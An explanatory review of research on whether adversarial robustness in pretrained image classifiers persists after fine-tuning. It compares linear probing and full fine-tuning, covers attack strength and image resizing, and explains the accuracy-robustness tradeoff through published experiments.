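# Whether the robustness of pretrained models survives fine-tuning

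## What do "robust" and "survive fine-tuning" mean?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to still answer correctly when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Ordinary classifiers have almost no adversarial robustness. Researchers can train classifiers to be robust, but this takes a lot of computing time.

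Few people who use a classifier train it from scratch. A company or laboratory first pretrains a network on a large general dataset such as ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes. Other people then download the network and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own, perhaps of aircraft types or dog breeds. If the original network was robust, they will want to know whether the fine-tuned one is too. Both "robust" and "survive" need defining first, because researchers establish robustness either by attack or by proof, and they mean at least three different things when they write that it transfers or persists.

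### Adversarial examples

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a glacier. The file stores each pixel as three brightness values (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255. An attacker raises or lowers these values by at most 8 each. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier now labels it "street". The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input that hardly differs from a natural one but that the model gets wrong.

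The limit of 8 levels is the perturbation size, ε, usually written 8/255 because software rescales brightness to run from 0 to 1. It limits the change to each individual value, which is called an ℓ∞ bound. Other norms limit the change to the whole picture (the ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the change), so the same ε means something different in each norm.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a named attack of a stated size. An ordinary model can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) reports that a conventionally trained classifier had a clean accuracy of 95.01% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, and a robust accuracy of 0.00% under an attack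 of size 8/255.

### Adversarial training and the PGD attack

The main remedy is adversarial training, which means training the model on images that have already been through an attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with a minimum on the outside and a maximum on the inside:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; y)\right]$$

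Here x is an image, y is its correct class, θ is the network's weights, and δ is the attacker's change to the image. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and 𝔼 is the average over the data D. The inner maximum represents an attacker finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum represents a trainer choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If training pushed the whole expression close to zero, hardly any allowed change would fool the model. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network because the loss has many separate peaks, so training uses an approximation.

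That approximation is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For every pixel value this gives the direction, up or down, that makes the model's answer worse.
3. Move every value a small fixed step in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed further than ε from the original, and return to step 2.

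For example, in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023), Hua, Gu and colleagues train with seven rounds of this at steps of 2/255 and test with ten. Each round adds a forward and backward pass through the network for every image in every epoch. According to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of fine-tuning for robustness, training with ten rounds takes about ten times as much compute as ordinary training.

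### Why researchers trust AutoAttack more

PGD is also used to test robustness, and for some years it was the usual test. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed how the test can go wrong. PGD uses a fixed step size, and the result depends heavily on it. PGD also usually uses the cross-entropy loss. When a model is extremely confident in the right class, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, making the model look robust without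 changing its decisions.

AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings for every model. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that does not change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Using several attacks matters because a model can withstand one and fail against another. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy against the first version of PGD and 0.00% against the second.

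Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. They got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Much of AutoAttack's appeal is that its settings are fixed, so researchers cannot pick, even by accident, the settings that make a new defence look best. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy for each entry, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

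### Attacked and proved

Every robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper estimate, so a measured 50% means the true figure is 50% or lower. The model is not robust on an image if the attack finds a harmful change to it, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. Mądry and colleagues concede that one can never be certain that an attack has found the worst case.

A certificate is a proof, for one network and one image, that no change to the image within a stated radius alters the network's answer. (For randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image, the proof holds up to a small stated error probability.) Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have such a proof. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The two bounds are occasionally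 close. For a model of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein measured 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the certified figure was 93.32%, so the true value lies between them. On harder images the gap is usually much wider, and in 2020 they judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training at large perturbation sizes. No new attack can overturn a certificate, but it applies only to the network whose weights were used to compute it.

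### Backbone, head and the ways of fine-tuning

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern et al., 2022) writes a classifier as f(x) = W g(x). The backbone g is the stack of pretrained layers that turns an image into a list of numbers, called its features. The head W is a matrix with one row per class, and multiplying a row by the features gives the score of that class. A new task has new classes, so whoever adapts the model has to replace the head but can choose what to do with the backbone.

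Linear probing freezes the backbone and trains only the new head. On a common network with 2,048 features, a head for 100 classes has about 205,000 weights, compared with roughly 25 million in the backbone. Full fine-tuning trains the backbone and head together, and there are several ways to do it. *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, for example, treats five and fifty passes over the data as separate protocols.

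Parameter-efficient fine-tuning lies in between, and Hua and colleagues compare four kinds of it. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the pretrained weight matrices fixed and adds to some of them a learned correction, the product of two much smaller matrices. Adapters are small modules added to the network that compress the features into fewer numbers and expand them again. Bias tuning changes only the constants that the layers add to their sums. Prompt tuning feeds extra trainable vectors into the layers alongside the image. All four also train a new head.

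Standard fine-tuning trains on unaltered examples of the new task, while adversarial fine-tuning, which some papers call robust fine-tuning, attacks each example before training on it. Any of the methods above can use either kind of example. In adversarial linear probing, for instance, the attack runs through the whole network, including the frozen layers, but training changes only the head.

### Three readings of "survives"

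Someone who asks whether robustness survives fine-tuning may be asking any of three questions.

(a) Does the same proved statement still hold for the changed network? A certificate might establish that no change to this image within the radius will change the network's answer from "glacier". Fine-tuning changes the weights, the classes, or both. A similar statement may be provable for the new network, but that takes a new proof or an argument that connects the two networks.

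(b) Is the adapted model robust on its new task even though it wasn't trained on attacks there? Shafahi and colleagues studied this by training only on natural images in the new domain, so that any robustness in the result had to come from the source model. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) has a related goal, which it calls "persistent robustness." The aim is to tune a single encoder (another word for backbone) adversarially once and have it stay robust across many tasks without retraining for each.

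(c) Does starting from a robust model make later adversarial training work better? Here the person adapting the model already generates attacks during fine-tuning and only has to choose which backbone to start from. The question is practical because nearly all widely used public backbones are non-robust, as *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) points out. Robust pretraining takes a lot of compute, and those who pretrain mostly aim for general-purpose features.

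The answers can differ widely, as in this invented example. A laboratory adversarially trains a network on 100 kinds of object. The network has a robust accuracy of 45%, and the laboratory also supplies a certificate for 30% of the test images. A railway company fine-tunes all the weights to recognise ten kinds of track defect. For comparison, it does the same with a conventional, non-robust backbone, and it tries both standard and adversarial fine-tuning. It gets the following results.

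| Starting backbone (invented figures) | Standard fine-tuning: clean / robust accuracy | Adversarial fine-tuning: clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 94% / 18% | 85% / 52% |
| Non-robust | 96% / 0% | 78% / 37% |

On reading (a), the answer is no, because the laboratory's certificates apply to different weights and classes, and the company cannot cite any of them for its track inspector. On reading (b), the answer is partly, because 18% is well above the conventional backbone's 0%, but more than four in five images still fail. On reading (c), the answer is yes, because the robust start adds 15 points of robust accuracy and 7 of clean accuracy. A paper reporting any one of these findings could fairly have a title about the transfer of robustness, but a reader who mistook that finding for one of the others would be badly misled.

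### Measuring what is left

The railway's 18% and the laboratory's 45% come from different tasks, so their ratio, 40%, is a very poor measure of how much of the robustness survived. Even a model that gives the same answer to every picture scores 10% under any attack when there are ten equally common classes, and 1% when there are 100.

A single number per dataset can't correct for difficulty either, because which task is harder depends on the backbone. Ngnawé and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned two standard transformer networks, ViT and Swin, with a perturbation size of 4/255. ViT reached a clean accuracy of 56.40% on dog breeds and 42.82% on bird species, while Swin reached 61.89% on the dogs and 72.25% on the birds. They also found signs that the order of difficulty depends on the perturbation size.

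The size of the attack can also reverse a ranking of methods. Hua and colleagues took a backbone pretrained against attacks of 4/255 and adapted it to dog breeds by six kinds of adversarial fine-tuning, each with a randomly initialised head. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, linear probing came first with 73.5%. At 8/255 it came fifth, with 30.9%. They conjecture that it fell because it relies on robustness inherited from the backbone, which had never been robust at 8/255. Testing above the pretraining size is legitimate if the adapted model will face such attacks, but a poor result there is weak evidence that fine-tuning destroyed robustness.

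The severity of a robustness test also depends on whether the attack comes before or after the image is resized. Networks pretrained on ImageNet take images of around 224 or 256 pixels a side, so CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels a side, have to be enlarged. An attacker controls 1,024 pixels before the enlargement, but 65,536 after an enlargement to 256 by 256, and can set each one separately. If the enlargement simply copies pixels into blocks, every attack on the small image is also possible on the large one, but not the reverse. In that case, the same ε is a more severe test after resizing than before.

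Hua and colleagues build the resizing into the model because they reason that a real attacker has no access to the preprocessed picture. Nern and colleagues instead adjust the perturbation size. They use 8/255 for a backbone that takes 32-pixel images and only 1/255 for one that takes 256-pixel images, because enlarging an image creates blocks of identical pixels. Both choices are defensible, but the robust accuracies of Nern and colleagues' two backbones do not belong in the same ranking.

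Robustness figures also depend on how strong the attack is and what the attacker knows. A weak attack inflates some methods' figures more than others. In the CIFAR-10 results of Hua and colleagues at 8/255, switching from ten-step PGD to AutoAttack lowers robust accuracy by about 4 points for adversarial full fine-tuning (59.12% to 54.9%) and by nearly 11 for adversarial linear probing (37.30% to 26.6%). PGD uses the gradients of the adapted model, while the attacker in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* uses only the public encoder to make images that might also fool models built on it. Resisting that attacker is useful, but easier than resisting one with access to the adapted model.

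The most informative comparison is usually with a control rather than with the pretraining task. The control is a non-robust backbone of the same design, fine-tuned in the same way on the same data and attacked identically. Shafahi and colleagues present their results this way, with natural and robust sources in adjoining rows. The new classes, the difficulty of the task and the resizing affect both models, so the difference between them is mostly due to starting from a robust backbone.

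Each row should give clean accuracy as well as robust accuracy, because a model can gain on one while losing on the other. Ngnawé and colleagues compare two versions of the same ViT, both adversarially fine-tuned on dog breeds. The first has higher robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255 (19.97% against 15.69%) but lower clean accuracy (56.40% against 70.69%). They propose comparing such models by "expected robustness", the average accuracy over all perturbation sizes from zero up to the target. The second version scores higher on this measure, 41.62% against 36.93%.

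## How much robustness is left after ordinary fine-tuning?

Most people who adapt a robust model want to fine-tune it on ordinary images, without running attacks during training. In the experiments below, robust accuracy after this kind of fine-tuning ranges from 0% to nearly 86%, depending on how much of the network the researchers retrained, what the new images looked like and how large an attack they used for the test.

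The main experiments date from 2019 to 2023, and robust backbones have improved a good deal since then. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, reports robust accuracies of 26% to 64% for robust ImageNet models under AutoAttack at 4/255. The ImageNet backbone in the oldest experiment had a robust accuracy of about 27% under PGD at 5/255, so it would probably fall near the bottom of that range. The older results are better for understanding what affects the size of the loss than for predicting what percentage of its robustness a current backbone would keep.

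### Retraining a robust network block by block

Shafahi and colleagues first ran a test in which the task stays the same. They took the robust CIFAR-10 classifier published by Mądry and colleagues and trained a robust classifier in the same way on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same small size but 100 classes. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, robust accuracy was 45.84% for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 22.76% for the CIFAR-100 classifier.

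They divided the network into 17 blocks. They reset the last block to random weights, retrained only that block on unaltered images from the same dataset, and attacked the result. Then they started again and did the same with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on until they were retraining the whole network. Each run had 20,000 training steps. Since the images and classes stayed the same, any loss of robustness had to come from the retraining.

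When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the final blocks of a robust network, it lost no robustness. Retraining just the head and the normalisation block before it even raised robust accuracy slightly. As they retrained blocks further back, robust accuracy dropped suddenly rather than a little with each block. Some drop was inevitable, because a network with all 17 blocks reset is an ordinary network trained from scratch, and those had a robust accuracy of 0.00%. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that a robust network owes its robustness mainly to the features that its earlier layers compute.

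The test is harsher than real fine-tuning, which starts from the pretrained weights instead of erasing them. It is therefore better evidence of where the robustness lies than of how much a fine-tuned model will keep.

### New heads on frozen backbones

If a model's robustness comes from its features, a new head trained on its frozen backbone should inherit some of it. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by training linear heads on unaltered images. For comparison, they repeated each transfer with a conventionally trained backbone of the same design. They measured robust accuracy against 20-step PGD attacks.

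| Pretraining data → new task | Attack size | Natural backbone: clean / robust accuracy | Robust backbone: clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.05% / 0.00% | 72.05% / 17.70% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 49.66% / 0.00% | 41.59% / 11.63% |
| Half the classes of CIFAR-100 → the other half | 8/255 | 71.44% / 0.00% | 58.48% / 15.86% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 90.49% / 0.01% | 88.33% / 22.66% |
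| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 72.84% / 0.05% | 68.88% / 15.21% |

The robust backbones gave some robustness every time, even though the new head was trained without any attack, while the natural backbones gave essentially none. This is strong evidence that the robustness was inherited from the backbone.

The robustness that remains is modest, though. On CIFAR-10, where a constant answer scores 10%, a network that inherited its robustness from CIFAR-100 had a robust accuracy of 17.70%, against 45.84% for one adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 itself. The ImageNet backbone did better, with 22.66% on CIFAR-10, but a network of the same design adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 reached 53.11% under the same PGD attack. On CIFAR-100, the transferred model reached 15.21% and the adversarially trained one 29.54%. The models transferred from ImageNet had higher clean accuracy than those adversarially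 trained on the target, and they took much less compute to produce. The model transferred from CIFAR-100 had lower clean accuracy than the network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, at 72.05% against 87.25%.

A robust backbone gives lower clean accuracy than a natural one, and the size of the gap depends on the pretraining data. On CIFAR-10, the gap is 11 points after pretraining on CIFAR-100 and about 2 points after pretraining on ImageNet.

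Shafahi and colleagues make one comparison that flatters the method. They adversarially trained a network on 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes, froze it, and trained one head for those 50 classes and another for the remaining 50. Averaged over the two heads, clean accuracy was 61.72% and robust accuracy 20.51%. They set this beside the network adversarially trained on all 100 classes, which had 59.87% and 22.76%, and write that the transferred classifier matches its accuracy. But each head only had to choose among 50 classes, which is an easier job than choosing among 100. The difference between the two heads is more informative. Robust accuracy was 25.16% on the classes from pretraining and 15.86% on the unfamiliar ones, so new classes cost about nine points even when the pictures were of the same kind. (Part of this may be that one half is harder, since the natural backbone also did worse on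 it.)

A linear head on the ImageNet features could not fit all the CIFAR-100 training images, so they also tried heads with hidden layers of 2,048 units. One hidden layer was enough to fit every training image, but clean test accuracy did not improve. Robust accuracy under PGD seemed to rise with each extra layer. Suspiciously, it also rose for the natural backbone, from 0.00% with a linear head to 6.61% with five hidden layers.

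The likely cause is PGD's failure on overconfident models, which Croce and Hein later documented. Shafahi and colleagues switched to the Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss, which compares the raw class scores and does not flatten out when a model is very confident. The natural backbone's robust accuracy went back to 0.00%, while the robust backbone kept its robustness. So robustness can also carry over when the new head is nonlinear. On small datasets, however, a fine-tuned model that fits its training images perfectly can look more robust under PGD than it is.

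Linear probing on a robust backbone is most attractive when data are scarce. Shafahi and colleagues compared it with adversarial fine-tuning from the same ImageNet backbone, varying the number of CIFAR-100 training images per class. With very few images per class, linear probing on unaltered images gave higher clean and robust accuracy. Adversarial fine-tuning gave the more robust model when there were more images, but it took about three times as much compute.

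*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) fits with the idea that a frozen backbone passes on whatever robustness it has. It compares ordinary ResNets, some pretrained with labels and some without. The models that were more vulnerable on ImageNet were generally also more vulnerable after linear probing on other datasets. None of them had robust pretraining, so the result covers only differences in vulnerability among non-robust models.

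The other, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), is theoretical. It studies a simplified transformer that adapts to a new task from examples in its input, without changing any weights. After adversarial pretraining on a family of artificial classification tasks, a deep enough model of this kind can adapt to each task in the family using only unaltered examples and approach the best possible robustness. Ordinary pretraining can't achieve this even with unlimited data. The proof shows that robust adaptation without new attacks is possible in principle, but it covers a model and data far simpler than any in the table above.

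### Unfreezing the backbone

Many users will choose full fine-tuning over linear probing because it usually gives better clean accuracy. Nern and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of the two. They took two robust convolutional networks from RobustBench, one pretrained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet, and adapted each to CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of ten classes of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene, such as forest, glacier and street).

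Using only unaltered images, they adapted each backbone in three ways: linear probing, full fine-tuning, and probing followed by fine-tuning, which trains the new head first and then all the weights together. The attack was 20-step PGD, at the sizes given in the table.

| Backbone and attack size | Method | CIFAR-10: clean / robust | Fashion-MNIST: clean / robust | Intel Image: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
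| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Linear probing | 70.9% / 42.2% | 84% / 56.2% | 78.5% / 56.8% |
| | Full fine-tuning | 94.2% / 3.9% | 95.1% / 40% | 90.1% / 7.5% |
| | Probing, then fine-tuning | 93.9% / 1.4% | 95% / 36% | 89.2% / 27.1% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Linear probing | 92.4% / 15.8% | 87.2% / 0% | 91.2% / 85.3% |
| | Full fine-tuning | 98.6% / 38.4% | 95.7% / 63.5% | 93.9% / 85.8% |
| | Probing, then fine-tuning | 98.5% / 44.5% | 95.6% / 73.9% | 93.9% / 85.9% |

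The upper half of the table suggests that freezing the backbone keeps its robustness and full fine-tuning destroys it. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 23 points and lowered robust accuracy by 38 points. Shafahi and colleagues got a similar result on the same pair of datasets. They also trained the head first and then the rest of the network, with a penalty on changes to the features that was too weak to have much effect, and ended with 89.07% clean accuracy and 0.61% robust accuracy. The two groups used different robust networks, which makes the agreement more convincing.

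The rule fails in the lower half. With the ImageNet backbone, linear probing had the worst clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and left no robustness on Fashion-MNIST. Probing followed by fine-tuning was the best of the three methods, although it had removed nearly all of the CIFAR-100 backbone's robustness on CIFAR-10. On Intel Image, the choice of method hardly mattered with the ImageNet backbone, where robust accuracy ranged from 85.3% to 85.9%, but the same three methods gave 56.8%, 7.5% and 27.1% with the CIFAR-100 backbone.

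The higher figures in the lower half are not evidence that ImageNet backbones keep more robustness, because the attack on them was eight times smaller. The comparison also has no ordinary backbone as a control, which matters most at 1/255. An attack of 8/255 reduces an ordinary model's accuracy to about 0%, so any accuracy that remains must come from robust pretraining, but a weaker attack leaves ordinary models with some accuracy. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an ordinary vision transformer on Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, and at the end of training it still had about 10% robust accuracy under PGD at 1/255. The network and dataset are different, so this 10% can't be subtracted directly from the 38.4% that full fine-tuning reached on CIFAR-10, but some of that 38.4% might have been there without robust pretraining.

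All of these robust accuracies are also probably somewhat too high. Nern and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, and they chose the PGD step size that moved the backbone's features furthest, which may not be the one that causes the most errors.

### The effect of enlarging the images

Part of the reversal may come from how Nern and colleagues prepared the images. The ImageNet backbone takes 256-by-256-pixel images, so they enlarged CIFAR-10 images eightfold in each direction and Fashion-MNIST images about ninefold. The Intel Image photographs, which are 150 pixels a side, needed much less enlargement and were the ones on which linear probing worked well.

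Nern and colleagues repeated the linear probing on CIFAR-10 with the images enlarged less. As the images shrank from 256 pixels a side to 128 and then 64, clean accuracy fell from 92% to 86% and then 64%. Robust accuracy rose from 16% to 57%, then fell to 48%. Reducing the side from 256 to 128 pixels added 41 points of robust accuracy, more than the 29-point gap between the best and worst methods at 256 pixels.

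At 128 pixels, linear probing beats the 44.5% that probing followed by fine-tuning achieved at 256, although its clean accuracy is about 12 points lower. The paper reports results at the smaller sizes only for linear probing. Full fine-tuning might have gained just as much from smaller images, in which case the order of the methods would not change again.

There are two possible reasons for the improvement, and the experiment does not separate them. Enlarged thumbnails are blocky or blurred, unlike the photographs from pretraining, so enlarging them less may bring them closer to what the backbone handles well. The attack may also have become weaker, because if it acts on the enlarged image, as the smaller ε for this backbone suggests, halving the width and height leaves the attacker a quarter as many pixels to change. Someone choosing a preprocessing step for a real system would want to compare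 the options under the same attack on the original small image.

### Robustness to noise, blur and weather

Yamada and Otani (2022) studied a similar question in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, but they looked mainly at common corruptions, such as noise, blur, snow and contrast changes. Their results on these corruptions are not evidence about attacks, because the corruptions aren't chosen to fool a particular model, and a network can handle them well while failing completely under PGD.

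One study compared four backbones pretrained on ImageNet. One was an ordinary ResNet-50. Two were ResNet-50s trained on altered images to make them robust to corruption, one with ANT and the other with DeepAug+AugMix. The fourth was Swin-T, a small vision transformer of similar size with no robustness training. The study adapted each backbone to object detection on COCO and to semantic segmentation on ADE20K, where the model assigns a class to every pixel. It then tested the models on images with 15 kinds of corruption and measured how far each model's score fell, as a percentage of its score on clean images.

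With the backbone frozen, much of the robustness carried over. Under noise, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 36.09% of its detection score, while the DeepAug+AugMix version lost 16.39%. In segmentation, the losses were 48.98% and 20.07%. The benefit depended on the type of corruption, however. The ANT version lost 17.78% of its segmentation score under noise, but it lost 25.62% under weather effects, about the same as the ordinary network's 25.68%.

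After full fine-tuning, the two specially trained ResNets were still more robust than the ordinary one in detection and segmentation. Swin-T did best, despite having no robustness training. On CIFAR-10, the specially trained ResNets no longer had an advantage, and the ordinary ResNet-50 lost the least of the ResNets. Yamada and Otani suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite robustness stored in the weights but leaves the architecture unchanged, so robustness that comes from the architecture is more likely to survive. This is plausible, but they tested only two families of architecture, as they acknowledge.

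In one section heading of their paper, they claim that adversarially trained networks do not transfer robustness to downstream tasks. They took four ResNet-50s adversarially trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 perturbation sizes of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5, and fully fine-tuned each on COCO and ADE20K. But they tested the fine-tuned models on corruptions, not adversarial attacks, so the experiment can't show whether adversarial robustness survived.

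Even for corruptions, the heading overstates the result. The network trained at 0.1 was the least affected by corruptions on ImageNet, but after fine-tuning it was the most affected, in relative terms, on both new tasks. The networks with stronger adversarial training lost a smaller share of their clean scores on those tasks.

That smaller share is weak evidence in their favour, because their clean scores were lower to begin with. Relative loss was misleading in another experiment by Yamada and Otani, who fine-tuned one backbone for detection with and without corrupted training images. Training with corrupted images reduced the relative loss from 22.29% to 21.21%, but it also lowered the score on clean images, and the score on corrupted images fell from 28.30 to 24.80.

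### What the size of the loss depends on

In every matched comparison by Shafahi and colleagues, models transferred from a robust backbone were more robust under attack than those transferred from a natural one. But the transferred models had lower robust accuracy than the source model did on its own task. For instance, the ImageNet source model had about 27% robust accuracy on ImageNet, while the models transferred from it had 22.66% on CIFAR-10 and 15.21% on CIFAR-100.

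Robustness often falls relative to the source task, but not always. With a new head trained on CIFAR-100, Nern and colleagues' CIFAR-100 backbone had a clean accuracy of 67.3% and a robust accuracy of 46.8%. Linear probing on Intel Image gave a robust accuracy of 56.8%, but that task is easier because it has six classes instead of 100. A fairer measure is the share of correctly classified images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. This share is about 70% on CIFAR-100, 72% on Intel Image, 67% on Fashion-MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10. By this measure, the frozen backbone lost a noticeable amount of robustness on CIFAR-10 and practically none on Intel Image.

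The distance between the new images and the pretraining images matters for a frozen backbone. Nern and colleagues tested this by linear probing on increasingly degraded copies of CIFAR-100, which kept the classes the same. With the heaviest zoom blur, clean accuracy fell by 3.4 points, from 67.3% to 63.9%, and robust accuracy fell by 11.3 points, from 46.8% to 35.5%. Heavy random noise lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points and robust accuracy by 5.9. A user who checks only clean accuracy on the new data could easily underestimate the loss of robustness.

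When fine-tuning can change the backbone, the robustness left also depends on how far the weights move. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves them. Yamada and Otani fine-tuned a corruption-robust ResNet-50 at several learning rates and found that smaller rates preserved more of its relative robustness but gave lower clean scores for the same amount of computing. Learning rates may also help explain differences between studies. For full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, Yamada and Otani started at 0.01, while Nern and colleagues started at 0.001.

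When fine-tuning stops can affect robustness as much as the method used. Li and colleagues fine-tuned 231 models from the same ordinary vision transformer, using seven methods. To measure adversarial robustness, they attacked the models repeatedly during training on five datasets. On Caltech256, robust accuracy at 1/255 rose to about 25% after about 400 training steps and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy reached roughly 90% within the first 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy rises at first because a new head has to learn the classes before it can get any image right, attacked or not. Training to convergence may then lose more than half of the model's peak robustness.

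Li and colleagues also scored each method on the best balance of clean and robust accuracy it reached during training. Linear probing and full fine-tuning were both below average on all five datasets. Bias tuning did best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a compact form of adapter did best on the other three. Linear probing's poor results fit the earlier experiments, because freezing a backbone can only preserve robustness it already has. Li and colleagues leave adversarially trained backbones to future work, so it is not yet known whether those show the same early peak and later decline.

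## Why does fine-tuning remove robustness?

In the Caltech256 experiment by Li and colleagues, robust accuracy fell from about 25% to about 10% while clean accuracy stayed near 90%. This can happen because standard fine-tuning only measures a model's answers on unaltered images. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L(\theta,\; x,\; y)\right],$$

while adversarial training also has a maximum over the allowed changes δ inside the average. Without that maximum, two networks that give the same scores on every training image have the same loss, even if one is robust around those images and the other is not. If a change to the weights destroys robustness but leaves the scores alone, the loss stays the same and nothing in later training reverses the change.

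Standard fine-tuning does nothing to protect robustness, but that alone doesn't explain why it so often reduces it, since the weights might just as well change in ways that don't harm it. One likely reason for the loss is that some patterns in the data improve clean accuracy but are easy for an attacker to change.

### Strong and weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that this happens in a simple artificial task. The model has to predict a label y, either +1 or −1, from a list of numbers called features. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The version below also has 100 weak features, each equal to 0.3y plus random noise with a variance of 1.

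The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 62% of the time, but the weak features together are very informative because most of the noise cancels. The most accurate rule weighs each feature by its evidence for one label over the other, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The strong feature provides ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 units of evidence. A weak feature with value x provides 0.6x units, which averages 0.18 in favour of the right label, so the 100 weak features provide 18 units on average. This rule is right 99.95% of the time.

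Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.6. The attacker can lower the strong feature from +1 only to 0.4, so its sign doesn't change. But the attack shifts the mean of the weak features from 0.3y to −0.3y, so their 18 units of evidence now point to the wrong label, and the rule's accuracy falls to 0.24%. A rule that uses only the sign of the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

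More data wouldn't solve the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this task, any rule with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ under such an attack, so a rule with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

The same example can represent fine-tuning. Suppose a robust model starts with all its weight on the strong feature, and training on clean data gradually increases the weight on the weak features. The strong feature's weight can stay at 2.94, its best value with or without the weak features.

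| Weight on each weak feature, as a share of its most accurate value | Clean accuracy | Accuracy when every feature may shift by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 78.2% |
| 10% | 95.1% | 14.2% |
| 25% | 99.3% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 99.9% | 0.2% |

By the time the weak features have a tenth of their final weight, the model has lost 81 points of robust accuracy and gained 0.1 points of clean accuracy, so someone who monitored only clean accuracy would not notice the change. The training loss falls from the first step because the weak features make the model more confident in its correct answers.

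The features of real images aren't labeled as strong or weak, and some tasks may allow a rule that is both accurate and robust. But Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a certain threshold. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when they gave it only the strongly correlated pixels. As they added weaker ones, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

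### Losing robustness without a rise in the training loss

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked a loss of robustness in a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with a one-step attack of size 8/255. This kind of training sometimes fails suddenly, leaving a model that withstands the one-step attack but not stronger ones. Pan saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

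Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which remained robust throughout. He then measured the network along a straight line from the averaged weights to the failed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy. Because the loss was almost flat along this line, Pan concludes that there was "no restoring force" in training to push the weights back.

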